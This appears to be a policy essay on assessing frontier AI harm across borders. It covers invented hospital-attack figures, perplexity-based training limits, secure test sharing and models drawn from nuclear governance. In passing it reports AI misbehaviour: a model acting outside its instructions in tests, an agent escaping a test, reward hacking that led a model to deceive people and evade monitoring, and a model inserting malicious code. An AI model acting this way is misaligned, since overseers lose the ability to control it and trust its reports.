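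Existing figures on exposure are poor. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites European data for the year to June 2024, which include 11,079 cyber incidents, 322 of them (about 3%) attacks on more than one EU country. That share leaves out attacks from abroad on a single country, so the true cross-border share could be far higher. The same report says that recorded AI incidents of all kinds rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so some of that growth may reflect more press coverage. Part of the problem can be measured directly. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, already scans the internet for vulnerable systems and sends the results to national response teams free of charge.

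An assessor should count benefits in the same unit as harm where possible, so that readers can compare the two. To measure the effect of a restriction, the assessor could compare organisations that got early access to a model with similar ones that had to wait. Anthropic, for example, knows who asked for Mythos Preview and when each organisation got it. The World Internet Conference says that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI, but supporting that claim would require an estimate of how fast AI would have spread without the controls.

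### One invented model in three countries

All the figures in this example are invented. A company finishes a closed model and uses it internally for three months before telling anyone. Testers then run it 100 times against a simulated hospital network, and it takes over the network in 30 runs. In two runs it acts outside its instructions. It gives no more help with chemical weapons than a textbook does. For biology, the testers have only written answers, so they can't say whether the model would help a beginner.

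The company launches the model worldwide with safeguards that stop 90% of attempted attacks. Five months later, a company elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and from then on safeguards stop nothing. In the first year after launch, attackers therefore achieve 62.5% of what they could with no safeguards at all:

(5 × 0.1 + 7 × 1) / 12 = 0.625.

The unit of harm is a day on which one hospital is out of service. For every 100 hospitals in a country,

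days lost = attempts × share vulnerable × success rate × share not stopped × days per takeover × 0.625.

In Country B, for example, this comes to 200 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 10 × 0.625 = 105 days. Hospitals also gain days of service by using the model for maintenance and scheduling.

| Per 100 hospitals, first year (invented figures) | Developer country | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks, if nothing blocked them | 200 | 200 | 200 |
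| Attempts that meet an unrepaired weakness | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Success rate against such a weakness | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Intrusions that nobody stops in time | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Days out of service after each takeover | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Days lost | 2 | 105 | 135 |
| Days gained | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Net result | +38 | +15 | −95 |

The developer country would rate this model as clearly beneficial, Country B as slightly beneficial and Country C as harmful. The model is equally capable everywhere, and each country would be right about its own hospitals. If the three countries had equal numbers of hospitals, the net effect across them would be harmful. If the developer country had ten times as many hospitals as each of the others, the total would be positive and hide the loss in Country C. An international assessment should therefore publish a result for each country as well as a total.

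This calculation excludes biological risk because nobody has a figure for it. The assessment should list that risk as unknown, since leaving it out of the total would amount to counting it as zero.

If the company had sold the closed model only at home, Country B would have avoided 7 days of attacks but lost 50 days of benefits, and its result would have fallen from +15 to −28. Country C's result would have fallen from −95 to −103. These results assume that the restriction doesn't delay the open-weight model. If it delayed that model by a month, for instance by making distillation harder, Country C would end up at −88 and prefer the restriction, while Country B would still be much better off without it. So two affected countries could disagree about a restriction even if they accepted every number in the assessment.

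### The figure that matters most

Some of these numbers are much less certain than others. The next table changes one number at a time for Country C and keeps the rest fixed.

| Figure for Country C (invented ranges) | Plausible range | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that meet an unrepaired weakness | 5% to 60% | +6 to −365 |
| Attempted attacks per 100 hospitals | 100 to 400 | −28 to −230 |
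| Success rate of the model | 22% to 40% | −59 to −140 |
| Time until the open-weight model | 7 to 4 months | −63 to −111 |
| Intrusions that nobody stops | 80% to 100% | −80 to −110 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the input with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values changes the answer most. Here that is the share of hospitals with an unrepaired weakness, the only input that decides whether the model does Country C more harm than good. Testing the model cannot reveal this share, but the health ministry could estimate it by surveying 100 hospitals. If 20 proved vulnerable, the true share would probably lie between 13% and 29%, which would put the net result between −48 and −156, and Country C would know that it was worse off.

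The ranges are invented too, and in a real assessment a different figure could matter most. If the testers had run the model only ten times and seen three successes, its true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Country C's result would then range from +8 to −253. Extra test runs are cheap, so an assessor should do them before drawing conclusions about any country's hospitals.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

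The calculation assumed that everyone accepted the same test of the model. In practice, testers use different tasks and allow different numbers of attempts, and their tests keep becoming too easy. A measure that every developer could report in the same way would solve part of this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so developers should compare how well their models predict it.

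Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text it has never seen. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right next token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always guessing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

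Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. He also expects today's methods of checking models to work less well at that level. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone.

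On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made this part of a broader proposal in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and they want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. When an agent escaped from a test in September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

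Perplexity has two advantages for an international assessor. A developer can measure it before the later stages of training and long before release, so it would give early notice of an unreleased model. It has also remained a good measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

OpenAI's figures also show how little warning a limit might give governments. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but only about seven weeks at the new one.

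### Comparing companies

Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because they are averaged over tokens and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same 600-character passage the same probability, for a total loss of 120. One splits the passage into 120 tokens and scores 1.0. The other splits it into 160 and scores 0.75, although it predicts the text no better. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models in this example a score of 0.2. Defenders of the proposal replied that this adjustment would not be hard.

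Choosing the test text is a bigger problem. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code. Other companies can't use that sample unless OpenAI shares it, and the score of any model trained on it would be meaningless. An assessor could instead ask each developer to freeze its models' weights, then test the models on documents that people wrote afterwards. The documents should come from many languages, because a model's skill in predicting American software is weak evidence of its ability in Tigrinya.

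A developer could also cheat. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be easy, but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, and that limiting loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure.

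His best evidence compares OpenAI's models on loss and on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. The figures below come from a column about his argument on the Chinese site Sina Finance (2026).

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same weakness over a longer period. OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens in that time.

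A limit on loss alone could make matters worse, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to earn rewards by cheating. According to the Sina column, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Lorica writes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

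Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The capability index is Anthropic's own, and a careless comparison could make the company's models look closer to a limit. But his central point doesn't depend on the index, because o3 is plainly far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming. Caputo (2025) raised the same objection almost two years earlier in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss progress by other means.

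Other researchers would measure how companies use their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and let auditors check the log. In their example, a company that is slowing down spends 20% of its computing on improving capabilities, compared with 66% for one that is not. They believe strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. This measure would include reinforcement learning. However, someone has to decide which work improves capabilities, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They prefer a rule that wrongly counts some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI.

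Country C could not get its answer from any of these measures, since the same perplexity score can accompany very different losses in different hospitals. Perplexity is better suited to deciding when an assessment should start. If a developer had to notify an assessor when a model in training reached a certain score, testers could prepare before the launch. A second trigger, based on performance after all training is complete, would catch models like o3.

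### How shared testing can spread danger

A good biology test contains correct answers to dangerous questions, and a good hacking test contains working attacks. Sharing these tests with more governments creates more places from which someone could steal them. Developers could train on a leaked test and make its results worthless. Even the results alone can help a rival, because a company that learns a method has worked elsewhere knows it is worth pursuing. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

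Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, separate four risks of working with a rival:

- the work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
- it may help the rival catch up;
- it may reveal sensitive information about something else, such as a power grid;
- it may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

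Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on evaluations and infrastructure, though they don't say that rivals should avoid joint evaluations. Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing a training run used, so it need not uncover anything new about a model. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what both sides already know. Both still carry risks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre could also learn how its owner protects it, and governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

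Their reasoning also applies to exposure. In their example, two countries jointly estimate how much damage AI-assisted hacking could do to infrastructure, which may require each to describe its infrastructure in detail. In the invented case, the figure that mattered most was the share of Country C's hospitals that were vulnerable. A list of those hospitals would give an attacker targets, but the percentage alone would help very little.

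### Sharing results without methods or weights

Rivals have solved similar problems before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much detail a flight would reveal. AI testers could similarly agree on how precisely to report their results. They might report only whether a model's success rate was below 10%, between 10% and 50%, or above 50%.

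For the invented model, the middle band would put Country C's result between −5 and −185. That range is wide but entirely negative, so Country C would know enough to prepare without seeing the test questions. With bands this broad, however, a model could improve from 11% to 49% without any change in its published result, so testers would need narrower bands near any level that triggers action.

The test could take place on an isolated computer that both sides had inspected. The developer would load its model, and the assessor would load its questions. A program would run the test, send out the agreed result and erase everything else. The developer would not see the questions, and the assessor would not get a copy of the weights. This works only if both sides trust the computer, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in such a system to fake compliance. They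 suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

Outsiders would also want to know that a tester hadn't changed its questions after seeing the answers. Before the test, the tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. If someone later disputed the result, a referee with security clearance could read the questions and check that they matched the hash. A match would prove that the questions hadn't changed, but the referee would still have to judge whether they were any good.

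METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a simpler protection. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, but METR could tell readers, including governments, that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it.

### The duty to assess harm across borders

International law already requires governments to assess some kinds of harm abroad. The Espoo Convention, which European and North American countries adopted in 1991, covers projects such as refineries and power stations. Before a government approves a listed project likely to cause significant harm in another country, it must notify that country, no later than it tells its own public. If the affected country wants to take part, it receives the environmental assessment, its residents can comment, and the two governments consult. The approving government must take the results into account and explain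 its decision, but the affected country has no veto.

Much of this would work for AI. An affected country would learn of a model no later than the public in the developer's country, and it could report how many of its hospitals were exposed. The contents the convention requires also resemble the seven parts. An assessment must describe the alternatives (including doing nothing where appropriate), the likely effects, the measures to reduce them and the gaps in knowledge. If governments disagree about whether serious harm is likely, the affected country can ask for an inquiry by independent experts. Romania requested one over a Ukrainian canal in the Danube delta, and in 2006 the experts concluded that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border.

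That inquiry took about two years, which is too slow for frontier AI, where an open-weight model can match a closed one in four to seven months. The duty also begins when a government decides to approve a project, but most countries don't require approval to release a model. And a model can affect nearly every country, not just a few neighbours as a power station does, so a developer country would have to send its notice to a shared register instead of negotiating with each government separately. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and China never joined.

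In 2010, the International Court of Justice extended the duty beyond the convention's members in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them. It held that assessing an industrial project's environmental effects "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where the project may cause significant harm across a border. But the court left each state to decide what its assessment should contain. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify properly. It did not find that the operating mill had polluted the river in breach of the treaty, and it let the mill keep running.

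A government could argue by analogy that releasing a dangerous model requires an assessment too. The analogy is weak because the judgment concerned a shared natural resource, and because a mill's owner controls what flows out of it, whereas most harm from an AI model would come from criminals who use it. The court might never hear even a strong argument, since neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Governments could make better use of the judgment by writing its principle into a new agreement, along with a list of what an assessment must contain, which the court did not supply.

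### A scale for AI incidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990, lets governments quickly describe an accident to people who aren't specialists. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7. Officials consider harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radiation inside a plant, and the failure of safety measures, so an event can get a rating even if nobody is hurt.

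That last feature would suit AI well. AISI found no damage from its accident in July, so a scale that counted only damage would score it zero, even though Mythos 5 had tried to put malicious code into a real project. Governments could also give an early rating and revise it, as Japan did when it raised Fukushima to level 7 a month after the accident began. A shared scale would help the planned channel between Washington and Beijing, since the two governments could agree to report everything above a certain level.

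The nuclear scale works because physicists can measure how much radioactive material has escaped. AI has no comparable quantity, so any claim that one AI incident was ten times as severe as another would be partly a matter of opinion. The nuclear scale also excludes deliberate acts, but much of the danger from AI comes from misuse. And under the nuclear scale each country rates its own accidents, which gives it a reason to rate them low. An AI scale could let an affected country publish its own rating alongside the one from the country where the AI was developed, so that any disagreement would be visible.

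### An agency like the IAEA

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and Gomes wants a similar body to oversee open weights. The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It can't punish countries that break the rules, but it can report them to the UN Security Council.

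Nuclear inspectors count a scarce physical material, and a theft of plutonium leaves less of it to count. A model's weights can be copied without changing the original, so the closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking chips. The plan would also ban some AI research, which goes far beyond assessment. But an assessor could use chip records alone to learn that a company was training a very large model before anyone announced it. The records would be less useful for detecting an advance like GLM-5.3, which came only from changes to the later stages of training.

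Inspectors can also miss what a country doesn't declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. An AI agency would need similar powers to look for undeclared data centres. Companies and armed forces would resist such inspections.

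International inspections would be politically harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Most countries that accept full IAEA inspections have no nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency that followed this pattern would inspect Brazil and Kenya thoroughly but barely inspect American and Chinese developers. To avoid this, it would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide.

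China and the United States have both shown some interest in shared rules, but not in the same ones. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. The World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the United Nations, and its AI safety programme has one co-lead in Beijing and one at the University of Cambridge. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October, soon after his summit with Xi, Trump rejected calls for such cooperation and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

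The IAEA's help for poorer members would be the easiest part of it to copy. Countries accept inspections partly because they get technical assistance in return. An AI agency could offer hospital surveys, training for response teams and access to defensive models, and ask members to report incidents and exposure in a common format. It could do this without inspectors or secret tests, and Country C would get the figure it most needed. For unreleased models, the agency would still depend on what American and Chinese developers chose to tell it.
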